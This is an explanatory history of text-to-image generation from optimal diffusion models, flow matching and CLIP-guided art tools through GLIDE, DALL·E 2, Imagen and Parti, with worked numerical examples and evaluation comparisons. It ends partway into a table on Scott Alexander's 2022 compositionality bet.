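An optimal diffusion model estimates the clean picture as an average of its training pictures, giving more weight to those closer to the noisy picture. Suppose the training set has two pictures, each a single pixel, with values −1 and 1. For a noisy value of 0.34 at a signal share of 0.64, the weights are about 18% and 82%, and the estimate is 0.64. Near the end of generation, at a signal share of 0.99, the same noisy value puts practically all the weight on the second picture, and the estimate is 1. Whatever the starting noise, generation ends at −1 or 1, never at a new value such as 0.8. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) cites several analyses that also conclude that optimal diffusion models can generate only their training data.

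Real diffusion models do make new pictures, so their networks must fall short of the optimum in some useful way. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) lists several explanations. Sam Buchanan and colleagues emphasise that a network may be too small to store its training set, while Tony Bonnaire and colleagues emphasise that networks seem to learn general patterns during training before they memorise individual pictures.

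*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024), by Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli, a co-author of the 2015 paper, attributes the models' ability to produce new pictures to the network's design. The perfect solution compares the whole noisy picture with every whole training picture. A convolutional network's small filters instead process patches, largely regardless of their position. The network can therefore match neighbouring patches to different training pictures, and the assembled picture may be new.

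An experiment in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) supports the explanation based on training time. The researchers trained two diffusion models on separate sets of 2,048 faces. Once memorisation began, the faces the two models generated grew steadily less alike and closer to each model's own training pictures. Stopping training before that point avoids most copying. Both sets were tiny, however, and a network trained on enough data may never start memorising.

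These explanations can all be partly right. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) describes their interaction as still unclear. Dhariwal and Nichol had compared a handful of their samples with the closest training pictures and found no copies, but such a small check could easily miss rare cases. Later text-to-image models sometimes reproduced training pictures.

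### Flow matching

Since 2022 many image generators have replaced DDPM's noising formula with a simpler one. Three groups proposed closely related versions that year, and the name comes from one of the papers, *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (2022), by Yaron Lipman and colleagues. In its most common form, the program draws a straight line from noise to picture:

x_t = (1 − t) × noise + t × picture,

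where t now runs from 0, pure noise, to 1, the finished picture. The network learns the velocity along the line, which is picture − noise, again by squared error. For the pixel with noise −0.5 and picture value 0.8, the velocity is 1.3. Halfway along, the pixel is at 0.15, and half a unit of time at that velocity takes it to 0.15 + 0.65 = 0.8.

One step would be enough if the network could predict the velocity of the right line, but many lines cross at any given point. The line from a noise value of 1.3 to a picture value of −1 also passes through 0.15 halfway, with a velocity of −2.3. The network learns the average velocity of all the lines through a point (*Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data*, 2026), so the actual path bends and the program still has to take several steps along it.

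*Symmetrical Flow Matching* (2025) treats diffusion as a special case of flow matching. Flow matching keeps much of diffusion's recipe, including random noise, a squared error with a fixed target, and generation in steps. Shirvani credits it with stable training and high-quality pictures in fewer steps. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) lists large-scale uses in images, video, speech, protein modelling and robotics. From 2023, transformers working on patches of a compressed picture also began to replace the U-Net. Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) combines such a transformer with flow matching.

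## 2021: CLIP and the artists who steered image generators with text

OpenAI announced CLIP on 5 January 2021, the same day as DALL·E. CLIP measures how well an image matches a piece of text but doesn't generate images. OpenAI had used it to rank the 512 images DALL·E generated for each prompt. It released CLIP for anyone to download but not DALL·E's transformer, so artists connected CLIP to image generators that were already public and made pictures from typed prompts without training any models.

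### Matching pictures with captions

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) has two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into an embedding and a text encoder that does the same for a caption. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained both from scratch on 400 million pairs of pictures and captions from the internet. (Alec Radford had also led the work on DCGAN.) To cover many subjects, the team searched for captions containing any of 500,000 words and phrases and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each.

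OpenAI's researchers first trained a network to predict each caption word for word, which is hard because people can describe the same photograph in many ways. That network learned to recognise ImageNet's classes three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted only which words a caption contained, in any order. Training a network to match whole captions to pictures was four times more efficient than the simpler method.

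Each training step works on a batch of pairs:

1. The encoders turn every picture and every caption into an embedding.
2. The program computes the cosine similarity of each picture with each caption. It is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
3. For each picture i, the program divides the similarities s by a number called the temperature, τ, and turns them into probabilities over the captions:

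p(caption j | picture i) = exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / τ)

4. The loss is the average of −log p for the correct captions. The program repeats the calculation in the other direction, from each caption to the pictures, and averages the two losses.

Suppose a batch has two image-caption pairs, and one image has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with the other. At a temperature of 1, the correct caption gets a probability of about 0.52, barely above chance. At a temperature of 0.01, dividing by 0.01 scales the similarities to 30 and 20, and the probability rises to 0.99995.

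The real batches had 32,768 pairs, which makes the task much harder. If all 32,767 wrong captions had a similarity of 0.20, the correct one at 0.30 would get a probability of only about 40%, even at a temperature of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, even a perfect model, with a similarity of 1 for the correct caption and −1 for all the others, would give the correct one a probability of 0.02%. Radford and colleagues let the network learn the temperature along with its weights, starting from 0.07, but kept it from falling below 0.01 to prevent unstable training.

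### What CLIP could recognise

CLIP can sort pictures into classes without any labelled examples. For ImageNet, it embeds the sentence "A photo of a ..." with each of the 1,000 class names filled in, and picks the sentence whose embedding is closest to the picture's. The best CLIP model got 76.2% of the pictures right, matching ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. The best earlier attempt without labels had reached 11.5%, though with far less data and computing.

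The wording affected accuracy, because a bare class name can be ambiguous (ImageNet includes both construction cranes and the birds) and internet captions are rarely a single word. The "photo" sentence added 1.3 points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different sentences added another 3.5. The 76.2% is also slightly inflated, because Radford and colleagues repeatedly checked their progress on the full test collections while developing CLIP.

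CLIP was less limited to photographs than earlier networks and was unusually good at recognising objects in sketches, cartoons and statues. In *Multimodal neurons* (2021), OpenAI researchers looked for the reason inside the network and found single units that respond to one subject in many forms. One responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Other units respond to particular art styles. This probably helped artists a great deal, since CLIP could score paintings as well as photographs.

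CLIP's weaknesses also affected the art that people made with it. It was only slightly better than guessing at counting objects, and it confused similar types of aircraft and similar species of flowers. It identified 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, compared with 99.75% for people, and a simple classifier working on the raw pixels did better. Radford and colleagues found almost nothing like those digits in the training data. They concluded that CLIP had not solved the problem of recognizing unfamiliar pictures, and that its training data covered so many pictures that few were unfamiliar.

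CLIP's ability to read text in images made it easy to fool. In an OpenAI example shown in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when a handwritten note saying "iPod" was stuck to it. It also classified a picture of a poodle as a piggy bank when dollar signs were added.

CLIP also learned biases from its internet training data. OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement describes a test with labels that included "criminal" and "animal". CLIP assigned labels of this kind to about 32% of the pictures of people aged 20 or under, and to about 9% after "child" was added as a label.

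### Steering a generator

CLIP is a neural network, so backpropagation can find how to change a picture to raise its score for a given text. DeepDream changed pictures in the same way but used a different score. In ML Berkeley's *Alien Dreams* (2021), a history of the new art scene, Charlie Snell writes that people took only a day to start using CLIP this way. The most notable of them were Ryan Murdock, an artist and machine-learning researcher, and Mario Klingemann, who made *Memories of Passersby I*.

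Changing the pixels directly tends to give noise, as it had in feature visualisation, so artists changed the latent code of a trained generator instead. The loop, in the version that Katherine Crowson and her co-authors later published, goes like this:

1. The generator turns a random latent code into a picture.
2. The program cuts many random crops out of the picture, then flips, tilts and recolours them and adds noise.
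3. CLIP embeds every crop. The program measures the angle between each embedding and the embedding of the prompt, squares it, and averages the results into a loss.
4. Backpropagation runs through CLIP, the crops and the generator to the latent code, and the program changes the code slightly to lower the loss.
5. The program repeats steps 1 to 4, about 400 times in all.

The weights of CLIP and the generator don't change. Raising the cosine similarity between a crop and the prompt from 0.20 to 0.30 lowers the squared angle between their CLIP embeddings from about 1.88 to 1.60 (in radians). To edit a picture, the user starts from its latent code instead of a random one.

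Murdock's Big Sleep, released in January 2021 a couple of weeks after CLIP, used BigGAN to generate images. The name refers to DeepDream and to the film noir *The Big Sleep*. BigGAN had learned only ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but CLIP's scores could steer it towards other subjects. In *Searching for Bernie*, a post on her blog AI Weirdness, Janelle Shane generated a recognisable giraffe in the *Great British Bake Off*, although ImageNet has no giraffe class.

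Many of her other runs failed. "Spiderman delivering pizza" began as something like a colourful emu, became incoherent, turned into a rough Spider-Man with one slice of pizza, and ended as a blank white picture. Shane explains that this happens when the search reaches extreme latent codes. A "Tyrannosaurus Rex with lasers" kept gaining fine texture but looked like a dog, perhaps because ImageNet has so many dogs. Three attempts at Bernie Sanders produced only neon blobs.

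### High scores without a coherent scene

A higher CLIP score doesn't always mean a better match. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) showed this in two experiments in *FuseDream*. In the first, they made tiny changes to a photograph's pixels to raise its score for an unrelated text. The score rose sharply, but the photograph looked the same. In the second, they started the loop from a BigGAN picture of a dog and gave it the prompt "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the dog only changed colour a little.

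Liu and colleagues fixed much of this by averaging the score over many copies of the picture that they had randomly recoloured, shifted, resized or partly blanked out. Pixel changes that wrongly raise the score of one copy usually fail on the others, so the loop can only raise the average by changing what the picture shows. With the averaged score, the same dog quickly became a white cat.

The choice of first picture also mattered, because the loop improves it only through small changes and can get stuck at a poor picture that no small change improves. Liu and colleagues therefore tried 10,000 random latent codes, kept at most 15 of the best, and optimised a weighted mixture of them.

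The generator also limited what the loop could produce. For "An elephant on top of a roof", BigGAN made an elephant with no trunk on an unrecognisable roof. To get around this, FuseDream generated two pictures, pasted one into the other, and adjusted both until they blended.

CLIP is not a good guide to composition. It was trained only to pick an image's caption out of thousands, and for that it is usually enough that the right things appear somewhere in the picture. The program also compares each crop with the whole prompt, which pushes every part of the picture towards showing the entire subject. That probably explains why these pictures often repeat their subject. Crowson and her co-authors found that randomly shifting and tilting the crops reduced the repetition.

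### VQGAN+CLIP

In April 2021 Crowson and Murdock replaced BigGAN with VQGAN, an autoencoder whose image tokens each represent a patch of the picture. The CLIP-guided loop uses only VQGAN's decoder, not the transformer that normally predicts the tokens. It adjusts the codes for the patches, so it can change one corner of the picture without redrawing the rest, and it isn't limited to a single ImageNet object in the center.

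Accounts differ over who had the idea of combining VQGAN with CLIP. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) credits Crowson, and says that Murdock developed a very similar technique at the same time, did not release it, and declined an invitation to be a co-author. Stochastic Labs, an arts residency, credits Murdock with originating the technique in its biography *Ryan Murdock (Advadnoun)*. PYTTI-Tools' *A brief history of PyTTI*, about a later program of the same kind, says that Murdock's work inspired Crowson's notebook. Big Sleep had already taken the larger step of using CLIP to search a generator's latent space.

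The 2022 paper added a penalty to the loss:

loss = CLIP loss + α × average of z²,

where z stands for the numbers in the latent code and α sets the strength of the penalty. This pulls codes that contribute little towards zero, and in the paper's examples it removes patches of unwanted texture. Crowson and colleagues then asked people to rate how well pictures matched 12 prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5. They compared their method with minDALL-E, an independent re-creation of DALL·E, and with a reduced public version of OpenAI's diffusion model GLIDE. The table also shows how long each system took on two kinds of graphics card. The K80 is an older card that Google offered free.

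| System | Average rating | Seconds per picture, K80 | Seconds per picture, V100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN+CLIP, first result | 4.6 | 935 | 188 |
| GLIDE, best of five | 3.3 with CLIP guidance, 2.3 with classifier-free guidance | 96 | 10 |
| minDALL-E, best of five | 2.7 | 216 | 16 |

VQGAN+CLIP had the highest rating for 11 of the 12 prompts, even though the other models got five tries at each. It had 227 million weights, compared with 1.3 billion for minDALL-E. The result is convincing for prompts like those in the test, such as "an astronaut in the style of van Gogh" or "effervescent hope". But Crowson and colleagues chose the prompts themselves, and many asked for an artistic style, which was their method's strength. Their conclusion that the method outperformed DALL·E and GLIDE goes further than the test supports, because OpenAI had refused them access to the full models.

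### Why the loop was slow

The CLIP loop needs hundreds of forward and backward passes through the generator and CLIP, with many crops each time. Researchers had sped up neural style transfer by training a second network in advance to replace the optimization, but a similar network for CLIP would have had to handle any prompt.

Crowson and colleagues wrote that a picture took less than three minutes to generate in a free notebook. But in their own timings it took more than 15 minutes on the K80, which they named as the best GPU easily available on a free account.

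The advantage of VQGAN+CLIP was that users had nothing to train. Crowson and colleagues estimated that someone would have to make about 16,000 pictures before minDALL-E, with its training included, used less computing. That comparison counts no training for VQGAN+CLIP, which is fair for a hobbyist but leaves out the computing OpenAI had already used to train CLIP. The largest CLIP model with a transformer as its image encoder took 12 days on 256 V100 cards, or about 74,000 card-hours, while the public GLIDE took about 19,000.

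### Notebooks

Most people ran the loop in Google Colab, a free service that runs code on Google's computers through a web browser. The code came as a notebook, a page of code cells with boxes for the prompt and settings. Anyone could copy a notebook and change it, and dozens of people did. By August 2021, *List of VQGAN+CLIP Implementations*, by ljvmiranda921, had ten entries, including Crowson's original, versions for beginners and one that drew pixel art. It also listed Murdock's Aleph-Image, which used the decoder from DALL·E. According to Snell, Murdock was posting pictures from that decoder less than eight hours after OpenAI released it.

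Companies soon offered the method to people who didn't want to write code. By 2022, more than a dozen commercial apps, including NightCafe and Wombo, used VQGAN+CLIP, and people had used it over 10 million times in these apps.

Crowson and colleagues noticed that users saw themselves as making the pictures together with the software. Many stopped the loop early, painted out the parts they didn't like, and restarted it from the edited picture. Some artists used the loop's unpredictability as material. Marisa Di Monda's three-panel film *Learning a blind eye* shows a different result for the same words on each panel, and Di Monda wrote the story while generating the pictures.

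### Writing prompts

Users found that they could change a picture's style by adding a few words to the prompt. The best-known example is the "unreal engine trick", which someone on the Discord server of EleutherAI, an open research group, discovered in 2021. Adding "rendered in unreal engine", a reference to a popular video game engine, made pictures look much more realistic and three-dimensional. Snell suggests this worked because CLIP's training data contained many polished game images with those words in the caption. Adding "trending on artstation", a reference to a website where professional illustrators show their work, had a similar effect.

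The "photo" sentence had helped CLIP recognise ImageNet's classes for the same reason. A prompt works best when it resembles the captions that accompanied similar pictures on the internet, so artists' names were especially effective. AI Weirdness' *My favorite nonexistent painter* reports that people got excellent results by adding the name of James Gurney, who painted the *Dinotopia* books and has many pictures online.

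Notebooks also accepted several prompts at once, each with a weight. Max Woolf, who blogs as minimaxir, demonstrated this in August 2021 with "cyberpunk forest by Salvador Dali:3 | artstationHQ | green and white:-1". The program computes a loss for each part, multiplies it by its weight and adds up the results, so the Dalí forest counts three times as much as the ArtStation look. The negative weight pushes the picture away from green and white. When Woolf started from a photograph of himself and used the prompt "Starry Night by Vincent Van Gogh", the program added a beard as well as the painting's colours.

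Most of this advice rested on a few striking pictures. *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2021) tested prompts more systematically, in five experiments that varied the wording, the random starting point, the number of steps, and the subject and style. Image quality differed significantly between more and less abstract styles, and it also depended on the combination of subject and style.

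Snell found Big Sleep's pictures painterly and VQGAN+CLIP's more like sculpture, as if someone had made the objects by hand. Right Click Save's *CLIP Art and the New Aesthetics of AI* describes a "busy, dream-like slickness". Crowson and colleagues weren't aiming for photographic realism. Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell, wrote in early 2022 that AI art had become "fully controllable". That was an overstatement, since the method could turn Spider-Man into a blank page, but it did offer a far wider choice of subjects than BigGAN's list of classes.

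### CLIP-guided diffusion and Disco Diffusion

In the summer of 2021 Crowson released a notebook that generated pictures with one of OpenAI's ImageNet diffusion models, which OpenAI had trained without captions. The notebook applied classifier guidance with CLIP in place of the classifier. Because OpenAI had trained CLIP on clean pictures, the program mainly gave it the diffusion model's current estimate of the finished picture instead of the noisy picture. Woolf found the results more realistic and less fantastical than VQGAN+CLIP's.

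Disco Diffusion grew out of this notebook. An artist known as Somnai published the first version on 29 October 2021. Its makers call it "a frankensteinian amalgamation of notebooks, models and techniques". According to the project's history, *Disco Diffusion* (2021), Daniel Russell had already tuned Crowson's notebook to work in 15 to 100 steps instead of 1,000. Other volunteers improved the crops, added scoring by several CLIP models at once and, in February 2022, added 3D animation.

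The program was still slow. With the default settings, it took about 240 steps and scored 64 crops at each, or more than 15,000 crops per picture. A picture took between five minutes and an hour, sometimes longer. The most important setting was how strongly CLIP guided the image. If the guidance was too strong, the colours became oversaturated, and whole areas could turn solid white or black. Users also noticed that a tall format improved results for prompts about giants, probably because photographers tend to frame tall things that way.

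CLIP-guided diffusion did not last long as a working tool. Replicate's *CLIP Guided Diffusion*, a hosted copy of the notebook, comes with a warning that it can be unstable and a recommendation to use much faster GLIDE models instead. Disco Diffusion's last listed update, on 31 December 2022, only repaired its 3D mode. Media Synthesis Museum now has an online demo, *CLIP-Guided Diffusion*, which its makers say is meant to "keep CLIP-guided diffusion alive".

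### CLIP's successors

CLIP's way of training an image encoder has lasted much longer. In 2025 and 2026 its main use is in multimodal language models, chatbots that accept pictures as input. The image encoder turns a picture into embeddings, and a second, small network converts them into a form the language model can process alongside words. *Combating Textual Noise and Redundancy* (2026) describes this arrangement in LLaVA-1.5, an influential open model that uses CLIP's own image encoder.

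Many newer models use encoders based on SigLIP, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. CLIP's loss compares each correct caption with every other caption in the batch, so it depends on the batch size. SigLIP treats each picture-caption pair as a separate yes-or-no question. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that this removes the dependence on batch size and makes training more stable. SigLIP 2 adds training tasks that help the encoder locate things within a picture. *Unified Pix Token And Word Token Generative Language Model* (2026) names Kimi 2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL among the open models that build on SigLIP.

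Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, combined 70 image encoders with three small language models and tested all 210 combinations on 11 benchmarks. Training that many models takes a lot of computing, so they also looked for a way to predict with less computing which encoder will suit a language model. Their method checks whether pictures that an encoder places close together have captions that the language model also places close together. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.90 with the measured results, where 1 would be a perfect ranking, compared with 0.57 to 0.67 for the best earlier method.

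## December 2021–June 2022: GLIDE, DALL·E 2, Imagen and Parti

While artists steered public generators with CLIP, OpenAI and Google trained much larger models directly on captioned pictures. Within seven months, OpenAI announced GLIDE and DALL·E 2, and Google announced Imagen and Parti. All four could turn a sentence into a nearly photographic image. The first three are diffusion models, while Parti predicts image tokens, as the first DALL·E did.

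### GLIDE and the test of two kinds of guidance

*GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) adapted the diffusion network that had beaten BigGAN on ImageNet to use captions instead of class labels. A transformer turns the caption into one embedding per token, and every attention layer of the image network can use all of them. This first model has 3.5 billion parameters and generates images of 64 by 64 pixels, which a second diffusion model with 1.5 billion parameters enlarges to 256 by 256. OpenAI trained GLIDE on the 250 million image-caption pairs it had used for DALL·E.

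Nichol and colleagues compared two ways of making a picture follow its caption. CLIP guidance, the method in Crowson's notebook, shifts each denoising step to raise CLIP's score. They trained a new CLIP on noisy pictures for this purpose. Classifier-free guidance amplifies the difference between the network's predictions with and without the caption.

CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much further. The researchers suspected that it did so by exploiting the scoring network, so they asked people to compare the pictures. They turned the votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess:

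| Guidance | Realism | Match with caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free | 82.7 | 110.9 |

In GLIDE's human evaluations, classifier-free guidance scored 156 Elo points higher than CLIP guidance on realism and 82 points higher on matching the caption. A lead of d points means an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so people should prefer classifier-free guidance in about 71% of pairs for realism and 62% for matching the caption. CLIP guidance hardly improved realism over unguided sampling.

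People also judged GLIDE's pictures more realistic than DALL·E's in 87% of comparisons and closer to the caption in 69%, even though CLIP had picked out DALL·E's best attempts. Some of that lead came from the blurring caused by DALL·E's autoencoder. When the researchers passed GLIDE's pictures through the same autoencoder, the figures fell to 66% and 61%. GLIDE used about as much training computation as DALL·E, with less than half the parameters.

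GLIDE could also edit pictures. A user erases a region and types what should go there, and the model fills the gap to match the surrounding light and style. An existing method did this without extra training by restoring the known part of the picture after each denoising step, but the network received only a noisy version of the surroundings and sometimes left visible edges. Nichol and colleagues trained GLIDE further on pictures with random regions erased, giving it the clean remainder and a mask marking the hole. In one sequence, they started from "a cozy living room" and added a painting of a corgi, a coffee table and a vase of flowers, one prompt at a time.

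### DALL·E 2: from caption to embedding to picture

In April 2022 Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, described DALL·E 2, which splits the job in two:

p(picture | caption) = p(image embedding | caption) × p(picture | image embedding, caption)

In DALL·E 2, a network called the prior turns the caption into a CLIP image embedding, the list of numbers that CLIP would produce for a matching picture. The decoder, a modified GLIDE, then generates a picture from that embedding, and two more diffusion models enlarge it from 64×64 pixels to 256×256 and then 1,024×1,024.

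Ramesh and colleagues found that the prior improved image quality, even though CLIP already places a caption's embedding near those of matching pictures. The FID was 7.99 with the prior, 16.55 when they fed the caption's embedding straight to the decoder, and 9.16 when they trained a decoder on caption embeddings from the start. People preferred the version with the prior to the decoder trained on caption embeddings in 57% of pairs for realism and 53% for matching the caption. The margin of error was about 3 points, so the caption-matching result is barely distinguishable from a tie.

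DALL·E 2's use of CLIP embeddings also gave users new ways to change a picture. The program can embed an existing picture and decode the result several times, producing variations that keep what CLIP recorded, such as the subject and style, and change the rest. It can also shift a picture's embedding by the difference between the embeddings of two captions, which turned a lion into a cub and a Victorian house into a modern one. The user only has to type two descriptions, whereas DCGAN's arithmetic with glasses required averaging hand-picked faces.

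In human comparisons with GLIDE, DALL·E 2 won 70.5% of the votes for variety but 48.9% for realism and 45.3% for matching the caption. Strong guidance pushes GLIDE towards one camera angle and colour scheme for each caption. DALL·E 2 first generates a CLIP image embedding that determines these features and differs from sample to sample, so its images remain varied when guidance is applied to the decoder.

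The embedding is also the likely source of DALL·E 2's best-known weakness, which was assigning attributes to the wrong objects. Given the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube", it mixed up the colours more often than GLIDE did. Ramesh and colleagues suggested that a CLIP embedding does not explicitly record which attribute belongs to which object, and that CLIP's training rarely requires it to. They had kept GLIDE's direct connection to the caption in the hope of avoiding this problem, but it helped little. DALL·E 2 also struggled with spelling, and produced incoherent lettering on a sign that should have read "deep learning". The network receives text in chunks that hide the individual letters, so it has to learn what each chunk looks like from pictures that contain it.

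### Imagen: a language model that had never seen a picture

Google responded in May 2022 with Imagen, described in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan et al., 2022). Imagen encodes the caption with T5-XXL, a language model trained only on text, and was trained without updating T5-XXL's weights. A 2-billion-parameter diffusion model then generates a 64 × 64-pixel image, and two smaller diffusion models enlarge it to 256 × 256 and then 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. During training, the enlarging models received small images with random noise added, along with the noise level, which taught them to repair flaws from the previous stage.

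The researchers tested whether enlarging the image network or the text encoder improved results more. They trained models with image networks of 300 million to 2 billion parameters and others with text encoders of increasing size, and plotted FID against CLIP score at many guidance settings. Both changes helped, but enlarging the text encoder helped much more. The comparison did not add equal numbers of parameters to each part, and the biggest encoder, at 4.6 billion, was more than twice the size of the biggest image network. A frozen encoder adds little computation to training, though, because researchers can compute all the caption embeddings once and store them.

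Versions using T5-XXL and CLIP's text encoder scored about the same on COCO captions, but people preferred the T5-XXL version on harder prompts.

Imagen also used stronger guidance than earlier systems. Pixel values should stay between −1 and 1, but strong guidance pushes the estimate of the clean picture outside that range, and the error builds up over many steps. Cutting values off at −1 and 1 turns estimates of 0.5, 1.2 and 2.0 into 0.5, 1 and 1, which erases the difference between the last two and gives garish colours. Saharia and colleagues instead found a limit s that nearly all the values stay within, cut off anything beyond it, and divided everything by s. With s = 2, the three values become 0.25, 0.6 and 1.

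On COCO captions, people judged Imagen's picture more realistic than the real photograph about 39% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. For captions that did not mention people, the figure was about 44%, so Imagen drew people less convincingly than other subjects.

COCO's captions are short and ordinary, so the Imagen team wrote DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts in 11 categories that include counting, position, colours, quoted text and misspelled words. Twenty-five raters per category compared eight random pictures from each of two systems. They preferred Imagen to DALL·E 2 for image quality in all 11 categories and for how well the pictures matched the prompt in seven.

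### Parti: four sizes of the same model

A month later a different Google team showed that token prediction could compete with diffusion. In *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) introduced Parti, which uses a transformer to translate a caption into 1,024 image tokens. Like DALL·E, Parti has a codebook of 8,192 entries, but its autoencoder descends from VQGAN and gives sharper pictures. Parti applies classifier-free guidance to the token predictions, and by default it generates 16 pictures and keeps the one that a matching network ranks highest.

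Yu and colleagues trained Parti at four sizes on the same data. FID on COCO fell from 14.10 at 350 million parameters to 10.71 at 750 million, 8.10 at 3 billion and 7.23 at 20 billion. Although the last drop was small, the pictures changed in ways that FID hardly measures. Given "a blue Porsche 356 parked in front of a yellow brick wall", the 3-billion model drew a clean-looking car that never existed, apparently a blend of several 1960s sports cars. Only the largest model drew the right car. It also spelled "Welcome Friends!" correctly on a sign hung on a kangaroo and drew the back of a violin correctly. These are single examples for each prompt, though the researchers did not hand-pick them.

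Yu and colleagues tested Parti on PartiPrompts, a set of more than 1,600 prompts they wrote, each labelled with a subject and a type of difficulty. People preferred the 20-billion-parameter model to the 3-billion-parameter one in 56.8% of comparisons on realism and 62.7% on matching the prompt. The larger model's lead on matching was especially clear for prompts that asked for writing in the image.

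### Which comparisons are fair

The table sets the four systems side by side. The percentages are the share of comparisons that each system won.

| System | Parameters | Training pairs | FID on COCO | Main human test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIDE | 5 billion | 250 million | 12.24 | Against DALL·E: realism 87%, caption 69% |
| DALL·E 2 | 5.5 billion, plus CLIP | 250 million (650 million for CLIP) | 10.39 | Against GLIDE: realism 48.9%, caption 45.3%, variety 70.5% |
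| Imagen | 3 billion, plus 4.6 billion frozen | 860 million | 7.27 | DrawBench, against DALL·E 2: ahead on quality in 11 of 11 categories, on the prompt in 7 |
| Parti | 20 billion | over 4 billion, mostly labelled images | 7.23 | PartiPrompts, against photographs found by search: realism 63.2%, prompt 75.9% |

The fairest comparison is between DALL·E 2 and GLIDE. OpenAI trained both on the same 250 million image-text pairs with nearly the same image network, and tuned the settings of both before the test, so the results mostly show what DALL·E 2's prior adds. The comparison between GLIDE and DALL·E is also reasonable, since their data and computation were similar and DALL·E had the advantage of having its best attempts selected.

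Imagen convincingly beat DALL·E 2 as a product, but the result is weaker evidence that its design was better, because Imagen had more than three times as many training pairs. Google also put together the prompt set. Two of its eleven categories came from people who had been looking for DALL·E 2's failures, which probably put DALL·E 2 at a disadvantage.

Parti and Imagen cannot be ranked from these figures. Their FIDs differ by 0.04, Parti's pictures are the best of 16 while Imagen's are random samples, and neither team had people compare the two. FID is also a poor guide here because it can disagree with people's judgments of realism. Yu and colleagues wrote a program that returns the closest real photograph in Parti's training data for each caption. It scored 17.97, worse than all four generators, partly because it kept returning the same photographs. Yet on COCO captions people found those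 photographs more realistic than Parti's pictures in 54.8% of comparisons.

The laboratories also got their best FIDs at weak guidance, which produces more varied images. GLIDE's FID comes from images generated at a guidance scale of 1.5, but its human tests used a scale of 3, so the two columns are based on different images.

### Limits on access

None of the four papers came with the full model. OpenAI released a smaller, 300-million-parameter version of GLIDE trained on data without pictures of people, which Crowson and colleagues had to use in their comparison. This version often failed to attach attributes to the right objects, which the full model could do. DALL·E 2 opened as a limited preview, using a different version from the one in the paper, trained on a larger and more heavily filtered dataset.

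Google released neither code nor a demonstration of Imagen, and it kept Parti private too. For Imagen, Saharia and colleagues cited the risk of harassment and misinformation, and an audit that had found pornography and racist slurs in LAION-400M, one of their training sets. Their own checks showed a bias towards lighter skin and Western gender stereotypes. These are serious reasons, but outsiders could not check the results and had to judge the systems from pictures shared by the companies or by the few people with accounts.

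### Counting, spelling and who does what to whom

Criticism started the month DALL·E 2 appeared. After one of them gained access, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) wrote in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* that it was "unquestionably extremely impressive" at making images but had particular trouble with negation and compositionality, the ability to work out the meaning of a whole from its parts and how they fit together. They also noted that an illustrator can pick the best of a hundred pictures, while a safety-critical system has to be far more reliable.

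In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) examined how DALL·E 2 depicts simple relations between things. The gap between its images and what people accept as depicting a relation was so large that they suspected the model's understanding of relations differs in kind from even that of infants. They argued that a cartoon radish walking a poodle shows that the model can combine unfamiliar things, but that compositionality also requires the rules that determine how things combine.

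The most detailed list of failures came from Parti's own makers:

- **Counting.** Parti could reliably draw up to seven objects of one kind. For "ten red apples", its eight top-ranked pictures had 8, 10, 9, 9, 9, 8, 11 and 6. With two kinds of object it failed almost completely.
- **Position.** It usually got above and below right, but left and right were close to random.
- **Negation.** Asked for a plate with no bananas, it drew bananas.
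- **Roles.** It would not put a horse on top of an astronaut unless the prompt avoided the word "riding", and even then most pictures were wrong.
- **Spelling.** A few letters were often off in short phrases, and errors grew with the complexity of the scene.

Yu and colleagues noted that WordsEye, a rule-based program from 2001, could handle counting, negation and position precisely. It did this by placing ready-made 3D objects according to the grammar of the sentence, so its range was much narrower than Parti's.

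*Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, a June 2022 paper, suggested that some of the garbled words in the model's images worked as prompts for particular subjects. It tested nonsense words from a picture of two farmers with subtitles. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds, and combining it with a phrase that seemed to mean insects produced birds eating insects in some of the pictures. The evidence is a handful of examples, which the paper calls very preliminary.

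### The compositionality bet

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, predicted that slightly better language models would soon fix most of these problems. A commenter called Vitor replied that the systems failed because they fundamentally lacked an internal model of the world. They bet $100. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, the best image model could get at least one picture entirely right in ten tries for three of five prompts. One prompt asked for a stained-glass picture of a library where a raven holding a key perches on a woman's shoulder. Another asked for an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick. Robots could stand in for people because some models refused to draw humans.

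Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the history of the attempts:

| Date | Model | Prompts right | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 | Alexander |
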